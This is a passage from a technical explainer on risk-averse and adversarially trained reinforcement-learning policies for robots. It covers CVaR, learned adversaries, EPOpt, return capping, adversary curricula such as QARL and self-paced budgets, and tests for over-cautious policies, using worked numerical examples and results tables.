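| 0.50 | 4.30 | 4.40 | 0 | detour |
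| 0.25 | −1.41 | 2.80 | 0 | detour |
| 0.10 | −10 | −2.00 | 0 | stay put |

The agent leaves the bridge when α drops below about 0.51 and gives up below about 0.13.

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the solution of a simple maximisation:

CVaR_α(R) = max over y of { y − (1/α) · E[max(y − R, 0)] }.

The best y is the value at risk. For the detour at α = 0.25, y is 6 and the formula gives 6 − 4 × 0.05 × 16 = 2.80, as in the table. Since the policy and y are both chosen to maximise the same expression, a program can improve them together.

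### The matching adversary

Now suppose that an adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but can't multiply any of them by more than 1/α. It does most harm by starting with the lowest return and multiplying each probability by 1/α until the new probabilities add up to 1. By then it has raised outcomes with a total nominal probability of α, and all better outcomes have probability zero. The expected return is now the average over the worst α of outcomes, so

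CVaR_α(R) = min of E_q[R] over all q with q ≤ p/α for every outcome,

where p gives the nominal probabilities and q the adversary's. At α = 0.5, this adversary doubles the chance of falling somewhere on the bridge from 14.3% to 28.5%, and the bridge is again worth 4.30.

The detour has a single exposed step, so a level of α there corresponds to a budget of ε = 0.05/α in the original game. The agent gives up at α ≈ 0.13 because ε is then 0.375, the same budget at which it gave up before.

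A designer can use the multiplier to choose α. If no bad outcome is likely to be more than three times as common as the nominal model predicts, α should be about 1/3. At that level the bridge is worth 1.44 and the detour 3.60.

The CVaR adversary, like the one behind entropic risk, can't produce an outcome whose nominal probability is zero, so in the original route example the bridge is worth 10 at every α. CVaR therefore protects only against bad outcomes that the designer has included in the model.

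### One budget for the whole episode

A learned adversary usually acts at every step, so it needs a limit that covers the whole episode. Chow and colleagues derived one in 2015. At step t, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state s′ by a factor δₜ(s′), keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. The product of these factors along any path through the episode may not exceed η = 1/α. Under this limit, the worst-case return of any fixed policy equals its CVaR at level α.

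After each step, the program divides the adversary's remaining budget by the factor for the state that occurred. The budget therefore shrinks if the adversary made that state more likely and grows if the adversary made it less likely.

At α = 0.5 the budget on the bridge starts at 2, so the adversary can double the chance of a fall at the first step to 10%. This lowers the chance of surviving the step from 95% to 90%, a factor of 0.947. If the agent survives, the budget rises to 2/0.947 = 2.11, and the adversary can raise the chance of a fall to 10.6% at the next step and 11.2% at the last. The total chance of a fall is then the 28.5% found above.

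In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) trained a neural-network adversary under this limit. They prove that the protagonist's policy at the game's equilibrium has the highest CVaR at level 1/η. If the players are only near equilibrium, so that neither could gain more than some small amount by changing its policy, the protagonist's CVaR is within that amount of the best possible. They also prove that their training method converges, but only when the rewards and transitions are smooth and convex, which is a strong assumption for neural networks.

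One test of the method used a small grid where the shortest path to the goal runs beside lava. The reward is −0.035 for each step, 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and a random action replaces one action in ten. Adversary budgets of 1, 25 and 100 correspond to α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01. With larger budgets, the protagonist learned paths farther from the lava.

The adversary used most of its budget near the start, where the agent is close to the lava. With a larger budget, it also learned to make random actions less common than usual while the agent was far from both the lava and the goal. This increased its budget for the end of the episode, when the agent had to pass the lava again. An adversary with a separate limit at each step would gain nothing by doing this.

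The table shows how many of ten training runs ended with an agent that walked to a wall and stayed there. The comparison method, IQN-CVaR, learns the whole distribution of returns and optimises its lower end.

| Method | α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

At α = 1 the adversary has a budget of 1, which doesn't allow it to change anything. Two ACReL runs still gave up, so the adversary can't have been the cause. Godbout and colleagues blame exploration, since an agent that knows only its position has to find the goal by chance. In other runs the agent gave up by jumping straight into the lava. They don't count these runs as failures, because jumping incurs a smaller penalty than waiting at a wall.

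### Training on the worst simulated models

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applied CVaR to errors in the simulator. It represents the designer's uncertainty as a probability distribution over physical parameters. In its version of Hopper, the torso mass has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and stays between 3 and 9. Ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia vary in a similar way. Each round of training has four steps.

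1. Draw 240 simulators from the distribution.
2. Run one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each.
3. Keep the episodes whose returns are in the worst α. (The paper calls this fraction ε.)
4. Update the policy on those episodes only, using TRPO.

At α = 0.1, EPOpt keeps 24 episodes and gives each ten times its normal weight. The adversary in the formula above would do the same, but EPOpt doesn't train one.

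Rajeswaran and colleagues trained Hopper policies at eight values of α and tested them on a grid of physical parameters. The table includes five of these policies and one trained on a single simulator with average parameters.

| α | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
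| 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |
| Single simulator | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduced the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile, a very good trade for most machines. Lowering it further to 0.05 reduced the mean by another 6%, and the 10th percentile also fell while the 5th hardly rose. With α at 0.05, each update uses only 12 episodes, so noisy training may explain these declines just as well as the stricter objective does.

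Most of the gain in mean return came from training on varied simulators, since even the α = 1 policy scored almost twice as much as the policy trained on a single simulator. Focusing on the worst cases mainly improved the low percentiles of return.

The policies also worked despite an error that the training distribution didn't include. When every training simulator had a torso mass of 6, the α = 0.1 policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though the range was narrower than when the mass varied in training.

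A designer can also reduce over-caution by fitting the distribution more closely to the target machine, because it then contains fewer implausible simulators and the worst tenth is less extreme. In another experiment, the true mass and friction were far from the values the initial distribution favoured. After each episode on the target machine (itself simulated), the program updated the distribution by Bayes' rule and retrained the policy. The robot hopped without falling after 5 episodes and had a good policy after 11, whereas training from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000.

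### Risk-averse RARL

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) adds a measure of risk to a game like RARL's. Each player has ten estimates of each action's value, trained on partly different data. For each training episode, it picks one estimate at random and uses it to choose every action. Before choosing an action, the protagonist subtracts 0.1 times the variance of its ten estimates from the one it picked, while the adversary adds 0.1 times the variance of its own. The adversary therefore tends towards situations where the outcome is uncertain, and the protagonist tends to avoid them.

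The variance mostly measures how little training data the agent has about an action. It isn't CVaR, and it doesn't measure how much returns vary from luck. After enough practice on the bridge, all ten estimates of its value would be 7.15, and the penalty would disappear even though the agent would still fall on 14% of attempts.

The test used a racing simulator that gives a reward of −2.5 for crashing or getting stuck. After every ten actions by the protagonist, the adversary took full control of the car for one action. The adversary joined only after 550,000 steps, because a protagonist that faced it from the start never earned any reward. The table gives the crash penalty per episode, averaged over each method's best results. Values nearer zero are better. All five versions use ten estimates.

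| Training | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random actions, with risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary, with risk terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training against an adversary without the risk terms made the car much safer under attack than training against random actions did, but less safe on an undisturbed track. With the risk terms, the car scored best in every test condition. An over-cautious car can also get a low crash penalty by driving slowly, so Pan and colleagues measured the car's progress separately.

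In testing, the car chose the action with the highest average estimate and ignored the variance, so the risk terms must have worked by changing the experience the two players collected in training. The result supports this way of exploring dangerous situations, but it provides little evidence of how a risk-averse objective affects a finished policy.

*UACER* (2025) also uses a group of value estimates to stabilise training against an adversary. According to the paper, simply taking a pessimistic estimate can hinder learning, so the method changes the weight on uncertainty as training proceeds.

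### When training never learns from success

The usual way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst fraction α of them. At α = 0.05 this discards 95% of the data, so training needs about twenty times as many episodes for an update of the same quality.

The discarded episodes are also the most successful ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls the result *blindness to success*. Its example is a maze where a short path to the goal passes a guard post and a longer path avoids it. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step subtracts 1 point, for up to 32 steps. A guard is present in one episode out of five and subtracts an average of 32 points from an agent that passes the post. The short path has the higher mean return, but the long path is best at α = 0.05.

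During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of some batches. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so none affected the policy. In most updates, the agent had missed both the guard and the goal in every episode in the worst 5%, scoring exactly −32.

Equal scores stop learning altogether. The update weights each episode by the difference between its return and the value at risk, and when all the kept returns are equal, that difference is zero. Suppose that the worst β of a policy's episodes have the same return and that β is larger than α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

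n · exp(−2N(β − α)²),

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, this is less than one in ten million even after a million updates. An agent learning the route example would have the same problem. If it still falls on 30% of its attempts at either route, then at α = 0.1 it learns only from falls that all score −10.

Their solution has two parts. The first is a schedule for α, which starts at 1, where every episode counts, and falls linearly to its target over the first 80% of training. It then stays there so that the policy can settle.

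The schedule failed on its own. The agent saw the long path succeed, but it learned to prefer the short one while α was high and kept taking it afterwards. They therefore added a sampler that makes difficult conditions more common, here by raising the guard's probability and average charge. The sampler also failed on its own, because without the schedule the agent still didn't see successes. With both, the agent learned to take the long path.

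The sampler chooses hard conditions as an adversary would, but training then gives those episodes less weight to correct for the oversampling. The objective is still the CVaR the designer chose, so a stronger sampler doesn't make the policy more cautious. The designer needs a simulator with adjustable conditions and a rough idea of which conditions matter.

In a second test, a car had to follow an erratic driver as closely as possible without a collision, at α = 0.01. Standard CVaR training kept the car too far back and gave a worse CVaR than even ordinary training. The combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28%. In a third test, a program set the number of servers for an online service with rare surges in demand. Standard CVaR training ran eight servers at all times. The combined method normally ran five and added more during a surge, which gave a better CVaR and a smaller loss in average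 performance. In both tests, much of the caution came from the training method, and the chosen α did not require it.

The Advis method of Andam and colleagues estimates returns under attack by reweighting ordinary episodes. An episode's weight is the product of one ratio for each step, so over a long episode it can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. Andam and colleagues limit this problem by using short stretches of each episode and raising the attack budget gradually.

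### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every episode but count any return above a cap C as C. They train the policy to maximise E[min(R, C)] and prove that this also maximises CVaR if C equals the value at risk of a CVaR-optimal policy.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows why. Since max(y − R, 0) = y − min(R, y), the expression that it maximises equals

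y · (1 − 1/α) + (1/α) · E[min(R, y)].

Once y is fixed at its best value, only the capped return depends on the policy.

In the route example at α = 0.5, the best choice is the detour, whose value at risk is 6. With C = 6, the capped returns average 3.72 for the bridge and 5.20 for the detour, so the agent takes the detour. Any cap from about 0.5 to 7.7 leads to the same choice, so C doesn't have to be exact. With a higher cap the agent takes the bridge, and with a lower one it stays put because success is worth too little to justify the risk of a fall.

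The right cap is unknown at the start, so the method moves C towards the current policy's value at risk after each update. This could stop an over-cautious policy from improving, because an agent that always stays put has a value at risk of 0, and with a cap of 0, no crossing could score better than waiting. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap, usually slightly above the score of a policy that does nothing.

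In a betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and places six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. At α = 0.2, the best policy makes moderate bets. Standard CVaR training produced a policy that bets nothing, while return capping produced one with a clearly higher CVaR.

They also used a harder version of the guarded maze, in which every step deducts a point, without the usual limit of 32. They ran each method six times at α = 0.05.

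| Method | Took the safe long path | Took the short path | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR training | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR training with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a smaller maze, the PPO version also found the long path every time, but return capping needed about half as many steps. In a route-planning task, the two methods performed similarly, except that two of the eight PPO runs never reached the goal.

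The minimum cap also needs tuning. In both mazes, a low minimum worked best. A minimum equal to the best policy's value at risk, which the theory allows, led the agent to the short path before it had discovered the long one. In a simulated moon landing, the low minimum didn't work reliably. The researchers instead based the minimum on the CVaR of an ordinary policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train. With that setting, the lander touched down on the safer side of the pad, while the PPO version remained very conservative and stopped improving.

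These results are strong evidence that standard CVaR training can produce over-cautious policies at values of α where better policies exist. The tasks were small, though, and none had a learned adversary.

### Risk over the whole return and risk at each step

CVaR of the whole return is awkward to optimise because the best action can depend on the rewards collected so far. If the return is capped at 6, for instance, an agent that has already earned 6 gains nothing from earning more. Mead and colleagues therefore add the running total of rewards to the state. Godbout and colleagues leave it out and accept that their policies may be slightly worse than the best possible.

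Many methods avoid the problem by applying CVaR separately at each step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(s′)] }.

The best action then depends only on the current state. But the objective is different, because the adversary may multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step, with no total budget across steps.

At α = 0.5, the per-step adversary doubles the chance of a fall to 10% at each exposed step. This makes the bridge worth 20 × 0.9³ − 10 = 4.58, compared with 4.30 under whole-return CVaR. The detour is worth 4.40 under both, so an agent trained on per-step CVaR takes the bridge and one trained on whole-return CVaR takes the detour. The per-step version is less cautious here because the adversary can never more than double a probability at any step, while the shared budget in the whole-return version grows each time the agent survives.

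When an accident needs several unlucky events, the per-step version is much more cautious. Suppose a robot falls only if it stumbles twice in a row, and each stumble has a 10% chance. The nominal chance of a fall is 1%. At α = 0.2, the whole-return adversary can raise this to 5%. The per-step adversary can raise the chance of each stumble to 50%, which raises the chance of a fall to 25%. If the robot earns 10 for staying upright and −10 for falling, the walk is worth 9 under whole-return CVaR and 5 under per-step CVaR. If a fall took five unlucky events, the per-step adversary could multiply the fall's probability by up to 5⁵ = 3,125.

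Mead and colleagues warn that per-step CVaR can be too conservative or too optimistic. A designer who chose α for whole episodes shouldn't reuse it in a per-step method.

Some methods apply the per-step form to uncertainty about the model instead of randomness in outcomes. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR at each step to the range of transition probabilities still consistent with the data. This range narrows as the agent collects data, so the policy's extra caution should fade.

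Chow and colleagues proposed solving the whole-return problem exactly by dynamic programming, with the current risk level added to the state. In 2023, Hau and colleagues showed that this decomposition can fail to find the best policy, because it in effect lets the agent choose its actions after the adversary has divided its budget among the possible next states, whereas a real policy has to choose first.

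A small example shows the error. A coin toss sends the agent to state A or state B. In B its return is 0. In A it can accept a guaranteed loss of 2, or take a gamble with a 20% chance of losing 10 and an 80% chance of gaining 2. At α = 0.5 the CVaR is −2 for either choice. The dynamic programme gives −1.2, because its calculation has the agent accept the loss when the adversary has made A very likely and gamble when the adversary has made A less likely. An agent relying on this value would wrongly refuse a guaranteed loss of 1.5 in place of the coin toss.

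An error of this kind makes a policy less cautious than the designer intended. ACReL's game avoids it because the protagonist never sees the adversary's remaining budget. But Godbout and colleagues judged their agents against "optimal" paths that they computed with Chow and colleagues' dynamic programme, so those paths may not be exactly optimal.

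## Raising the adversary's strength during training

Greenberg and colleagues lowered α gradually so that their agent could learn from successful episodes before training narrowed to the worst ones. A designer can similarly use an *adversary curriculum*, which starts a learned adversary weak and strengthens it as the protagonist improves.

Some schedules raise the adversary to full strength and then keep training the protagonist against it, which makes the final game easier to learn without changing which policy is best. Other schedules stop at a weaker adversary than the designer specified, which can change the best policy. In the route example, the agent should take the detour if the budget reaches its specified final value of ε = 0.15, however slowly it rises, but should take the bridge if the schedule stops at 0.10.

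### How a weak start helps

Suppose an untrained agent falls at 30% of exposed steps even when nothing disturbs it. Against an adversary with ε = 0.25, it survives each exposed step with probability 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525. The detour is then worth −1.6 and the bridge −7.1, so the agent learns to stay put and gets no more practice at crossing.

Without the adversary, the detour is worth 1.2 even to this clumsy agent, so the agent takes it and gets better at crossing. Once the agent no longer falls on its own, the detour is worth 2.0 at ε = 0.25, and the agent keeps taking it. The final game is the same in both cases, but only the agent that started without an adversary finds the solution.

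If f is the agent's own chance of falling at an exposed step, the detour is better than staying put as long as

(1 − f)(1 − ε) > 0.625.

At f = 0.3 the budget must stay below 0.107. Before the budget can reach 0.25, f has to fall below 0.167.

### Fixed ramps and success triggers

The simplest schedule raises the adversary's budget at a fixed rate. Sheng and colleagues proposed such a schedule, Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT), in 2022 for an adversary that alters the protagonist's actions. When Reddi and colleagues tested CAT, they kept the budget at zero for the first 40 of 200 training rounds, then raised it linearly to its full value at round 160.

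A fixed ramp fails if the adversary's budget grows faster than the agent learns to handle it. In the example above, an agent that still falls at 20% of exposed steps when ε reaches 0.25 will learn an over-cautious policy. A slower ramp lowers this risk but leaves less time to train at full strength.

A success trigger avoids the timing problem by raising the budget only while the protagonist's return is above a threshold. Reddi and colleagues built such a schedule, Force Curriculum, for the adversary's maximum force. It holds or lowers that maximum when the return is not above the threshold.

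If the threshold is too high, the schedule never finishes. In the route example, the best worst-case return at ε = 0.25 is 2.0. With a threshold of 3, the budget stops rising at about 0.19. With a threshold of 5, it stops at about 0.09, and the agent takes the bridge instead of the detour. The threshold then works like λ in FARR, and the designer has chosen a weaker game, perhaps without noticing. As with λ, a threshold of 0 or less gives no protection, because the agent can meet it by staying put.

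Another kind of trigger raises the budget when the return stops improving. This has a similar flaw, since the return also stops improving when the agent no longer attempts the task.

For attacks on observations, Wu and Vorobeychik proposed a more elaborate schedule in 2022. They train several policies at each attack strength, start the next stage from the best one, and skip any stage the policy can already handle. Choosing the best of several runs protects against a stage going badly by chance, but it takes more computation. Skipping is safe only if the policy is checked against a strong attack, because a weak one can make it seem ready for a harder stage when it isn't.

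### From random disturbances to deliberate ones

Reddi and colleagues' main method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), starts with an adversary that acts almost at random and gradually makes it choose more harmful disturbances. The maximum force stays fixed during training.

The idea comes from the *quantal response equilibrium* in economics, where players don't always choose their best action but choose better actions more often. In QARL, the adversary gets a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of its policy, multiplied by a temperature T. Its best policy then chooses disturbance w in state s with probability proportional to

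exp(−Q(s, w) / T),

where Q(s, w) is the protagonist's expected return after that disturbance. This is the same form as the adversary with a KL price, except that the adversary here pays for departing from random disturbances instead of from the nominal dynamics.

Suppose the adversary can push in one of two directions. One push leaves the protagonist with a return of 6 and the other with a return of 2.

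| Temperature T | Chance of the harmful push | Protagonist's average return |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 50% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 60% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 73% | 3.1 |
| 1 | 98% | 2.1 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the adversary always chooses the harmful push, and the game becomes the one in RARL. At a high temperature, the adversary may still push hard, but random pushes in different directions partly cancel out.

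Each training round has four steps.

1. Draw several temperatures from a gamma distribution, a probability distribution over positive numbers.
2. At each temperature, let the two players act and update the adversary.
3. Let them act again at the same temperatures and update the protagonist.
4. Estimate the protagonist's return, and move the gamma distribution towards a target concentrated near zero.

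Both players use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard training method that already includes a bonus for randomness, and both receive the temperature as an input. A deployed robot has no temperature to measure, so the designer must choose a value for the protagonist.

Step 4 requires the protagonist's expected return to stay above a floor ξ and the KL divergence between the new and old distributions to stay below a limit. Reddi and colleagues set ξ = 5 on Hopper, where a lower return means the policy has failed catastrophically. The floor is thus meant to prevent collapse, and a policy can meet it without a good gait.

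When the limit on each change was too small, the adversary was still partly random at the end of training. When it was too large, the adversary changed too suddenly for the protagonist to adapt, the return fell, and the schedule stalled. Reddi and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 on every task. With that limit, the distribution could reach its target in about 13 updates if the floor never restricted an update, so on an easy task the schedule may take up only a small part of training.

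The algorithm doesn't guarantee that the temperature will reach its target. If the protagonist can't keep its return above the floor, the adversary stays partly random, and the policy is the solution to a game with a weaker adversary than intended.

The adversary may also be less random at the start than the theory suggests. The average temperature starts at 0.05. At that temperature, a disturbance that lowers the return by 0.1 more than another is about seven times as likely under the formula. The floors on the control tasks range from 1 to 50, so differences in return are probably much larger than 0.1.

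### What QARL achieved

Reddi and colleagues compared six methods on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten random starts each. They measured robustness without an adversary, by changing properties such as mass and friction. The table gives average changes relative to ordinary SAC. MixedNE-LD is a version of RARL that adds noise to the updates to help training escape poor solutions.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
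|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The first column appears to be nominal return, although Reddi and colleagues also use "performance" for the return against a newly trained adversary.

QARL was the only adversarial method that didn't lower performance, and it had by far the largest gain in robustness. But the table doesn't show that schedules help in general. Force Curriculum used the same automatic scheme and floors as QARL, but did worse in both columns than RARL, which has no schedule. So how the adversary is weakened seems to matter more than starting it weak. An adversary with little force can still push in the same harmful direction every time, so the protagonist may learn to handle only that push. A random adversary gives it more varied practice.

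CAT is harder to compare with the others because its adversary acts through the protagonist's own motors and finds each disturbance by gradient descent instead of learning a policy. Its low score may therefore have little to do with the ramp.

In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of its path. RARL converged to a poor policy. The robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move towards the goal with the others, and it withstood winds four times as strong as those in training. Of the other methods, only Force Curriculum succeeded at that strength, and not every time.

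QARL found a policy that works in this wind, so RARL failed because of its training, not because the task was impossible. Lowering the wind limit in response would have given up robustness that the robot was able to learn.

### Avoiding a moving obstacle

*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025) applied the same schedule to a simulated Unitree GO1, a four-legged robot. The adversary is a moving obstacle that controls its own sideways speed and earns reward for getting close to the robot. Only the navigation policy, which chooses the robot's speed and direction, trains against the obstacle. A separately trained walking policy turns that speed and direction into joint positions.

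In the test, the robot faced a trained adversarial obstacle and two randomly placed stationary obstacles. The stationary obstacles were absent from training. The results cover ten random starts.

| Training | Reported robustness |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0.0% |
| Randomly moving obstacle | 0.0% |
| RARL | 0.13% ± 0.01% |
| With the temperature schedule | 0.39% ± 0.09% |

The schedule tripled RARL's score, but the robot still failed in most trials. Its success rate is unclear, since it was 39% if the reported scores are fractions with a misplaced percent sign, but close to zero if they are percentages.

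In the training curves, the robot trained with the schedule also succeeds more often, but each robot faces its own adversary. The scheduled adversary was deliberately more random early in training, so a higher success rate against it is not evidence of a better policy. Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues add that their method can handle only one obstacle in front of the robot at a time.

### A budget that sets its own pace

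Satheesh and colleagues cap the KL divergence at every step with a budget ε. During training, they raise ε according to how much the current policy would lose if ε were slightly larger.

For a single step, the loss per unit of budget is the matching price τ from the KL duality. The cap applies at every step, so the losses add up over the episode. Each one affects the next state's value, which the discount factor γ reduces once more. If τ̄ is the average price over the states and actions that the policy meets, the worst-case return therefore changes with ε at the rate

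−(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) · τ̄ = −[γ / (1 − γ)] · τ̄.

For a target budget ε\*, the schedule looks for the ε that maximises

worst-case return − h · (ε − ε\*)².

The *pacing parameter* h sets how strongly the schedule pulls the budget towards the target. After each round of training, the program takes a small step in the direction that increases this expression:

new ε = ε − step size × { [γ / (1 − γ)] · τ̄ + 2h(ε − ε\*) }.

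The first term in the braces lowers the budget when the policy is fragile. The second raises it whenever it is below the target. The budget comes to rest where the two cancel out:

ε = ε\* − [γ / (1 − γ)] · τ̄ / (2h).

This is below the target unless τ̄ is zero. For example, with γ = 0.99, τ̄ = 0.1 and a target of 1, the budget settles at about 0.75 if h = 20 and at 0.01 if h = 5.

The published algorithm keeps the budget ε between zero and its target, and it returns the policy it has when training ends, even if ε is still below the target. The convergence theorem allows for this gap, because its bound on the difference in robust value between the final budget and the target includes a term that longer training doesn't reduce. A higher h reduces that term but makes the budget rise faster, which again risks outpacing the agent's skill.

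### One target, three different policies

The route example shows how much the pacing parameter can matter. Suppose the budget starts at zero and the target is ε\* = 0.40, where the best choice is to stay put. The agent always makes the best choice at the current budget. Rewards are not discounted here, so the rate of loss is the slope of the worst-case return. Per unit of budget, it is 60(1 − ε)² for the bridge, 16 for the detour and 0 for staying put.

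| Pacing parameter h | Final budget | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | bridge |
| 100 | 0.32 | detour |
| 400 | 0.40 | stay put |

At h = 40, the pull towards the target starts at 2 × 40 × 0.40 = 32. The bridge loses 60 per unit of budget, which is more than the pull, so the budget stays at zero and the agent gets no training against the adversary. At h = 100, the pull starts at 80 and the budget rises. The agent switches to the detour at 0.1056, and the budget settles at 0.40 − 16/200 = 0.32. At h = 400, the budget would settle at 0.38 on the detour, but the agent gives up and stays put at 0.375. Staying put loses nothing as the budget rises, so the budget continues to its target of 0.40.

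The pacing parameter can thus determine both the speed of the schedule and the adversary's final strength. Its effect, like that of a penalty on the adversary, depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large in the earlier case with h = 20, the budget would stay at zero instead of settling at 0.75.

The last row of the table points to another weakness. Satheesh and colleagues treat a low dual variable τ as a sign that the agent has learned to handle the current budget, but τ is also low when the agent has stopped attempting the task. A floor on the return, like the one in QARL, would keep the budget from rising in that case, provided the floor is higher than the return for doing nothing.

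The added loss per unit of budget is also hard to estimate. When outcomes are random, the loss from a small KL cap ε grows with √ε, so the exact value is infinite at ε = 0. A schedule that used the exact value could never start from ε = 0. In practice it can, because a neural network predicts the value and its predictions are finite.

A KL adversary can do nothing in a simulator with deterministic transitions, so the exact reduction in value is zero at every budget. The standard simulators for Hopper and similar robots have deterministic transitions, and the algorithm records one next state for each action. If it averages only over that state, the budget lowers the value estimates by an amount that depends on the network's error. The results may then reflect pessimistic value estimates more than protection from an adversary.

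### The claimed 24.1% gain

In the version for the August 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, Satheesh and colleagues report that the schedule raised return under disturbance by an average of 24.1%. They tested it with three training methods (PPO, DDPG and SAC) on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Humanoid and Hopper. They trained each policy for a million steps, with five random starts, then tested it under random actions, noisy observations or altered physics, each at five strengths.

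There were six baselines:

- ordinary training, with ε = 0;
- a fixed budget at a high value;
- a straight ramp from zero to the target;
- a budget drawn at random between zero and the target;
- SPACE, which raises the budget when the robust value stops improving;
- ACCEL, which stores budgets that have a high average dual variable, then reuses and modifies them.

This table gives the PPO returns when the test rescaled the physical parameters by up to 10%, then by up to 50%.

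| Training | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1468 / 386 | 1625 / 611 | 1083 / 416 |
| Fixed budget | 1517 / 478 | 477 / 293 | 529 / 267 |
| Straight ramp | 1167 / 134 | 896 / 512 | 894 / 413 |
| Random budget | 1717 / 448 | 642 / 368 | 540 / 313 |
| SPACE | 1219 / 180 | 1352 / 581 | 1012 / 447 |
| Self-paced budget | 2339 / 935 | 2015 / 636 | 1280 / 474 |

In every column, the self-paced budget scored highest and the straight ramp scored below ordinary PPO. The self-paced budget came first or second in 154 of the 180 combinations of training method, robot and disturbance. The main exception was Hopper trained with DDPG, where a random budget did better at all five strengths of altered physics.

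The baseline for the 24.1% gain is less clear. It is fixed or heuristic schedules in the abstract but the second-strongest method in the results section. Many scores also have wide margins of error because they come from five random starts. On HalfCheetah at 10%, for example, the 95% confidence intervals are 2,339 ± 565 for the self-paced budget and 1,468 ± 491 for ordinary PPO.

All the test disturbances were random, so the results don't measure worst-case return at the target budget. The comparison with the ramp also mixes the two uses of a schedule. The ramp ended at the full target of 1, but the self-paced budget may have settled below 1, in which case its final policy was trained against a weaker adversary. Ending every run with the same amount of training at the same budget would separate the effect of the path from the effect of a weaker final adversary. Satheesh and colleagues do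 find that performance stays high when the pacing parameter changes by a factor of ten, which suggests that the method needs less tuning than the route example might imply.

### When the final game has no good solution

Raising the adversary's strength gradually doesn't help if the adversary makes the task unsolvable at full strength. If the budget in the route example rises to 0.40, the agent gives up before the budget gets there, and a slower schedule only delays this. Dennis and colleagues raised the adversary's limit gradually in their Hopper experiment, but the protagonist trained against the worst-case adversary still ended with a reward of zero.

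QARL also needs a sensible budget. Reddi and colleagues chose the adversary's maximum force by hand for each task, from 0.0005 on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, to 600 in the maze. They kept it small on sensitive tasks such as Acrobot because higher forces made the protagonist's policy collapse completely.

If a policy collapses near the end of a schedule, the designer can go back to a copy saved before the collapse. That copy may well be useful, but it has trained only up to the adversary's budget reached by then. The designer should judge that budget against the disturbances expected in use, as if it had been the original target.

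## Diagnosing a timid policy and choosing a setting

A policy that barely moves after adversarial training may need a weaker adversary or better training, or it may already be the best policy for the conditions it will face. Four tests, starting with the easiest, help a designer find out which.

1. Compare the policy's nominal return with that of an ordinary policy trained for the same number of steps.
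2. Test both policies at disturbance strengths from zero to beyond the training budget.
3. Freeze the adversary and train a fresh protagonist against it.
4. Weaken the adversary, fine-tune the policy, and repeat the first two tests.

### Comparing with an ordinary policy

The ordinary policy gives a rough idea of how much nominal return is available, although it may be poorly trained. The comparison is fairest if both policies have the same network, amount of tuning and number of training steps. Andam and colleagues, for example, gave every method two million steps and the same network. If the total includes steps used to train the adversary, the protagonist may have had far fewer for its own updates, and a low score may only mean that it needs more training.

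The designer should also record the return for doing nothing. A policy that earns about the same has probably given up.

The route example illustrates the second test. This table gives the returns of policies trained at three budgets when an adversary of each strength attacks them.

| Trained at | Choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | bridge | 10 | 4.58 | 0.24 | −3.14 | −5.68 |
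| ε = 0.15 | detour | 6 | 4.40 | 2.80 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| ε = 0.40 | stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy's return is low and stays level as the strength rises, as in the last row, it is probably avoiding the task. The detour shows a normal trade-off, since it starts below the bridge and overtakes it at higher strengths. A policy that scores below the ordinary policy at every strength has gained no robustness, so either the training failed or the test disturbances were too different from those in training.

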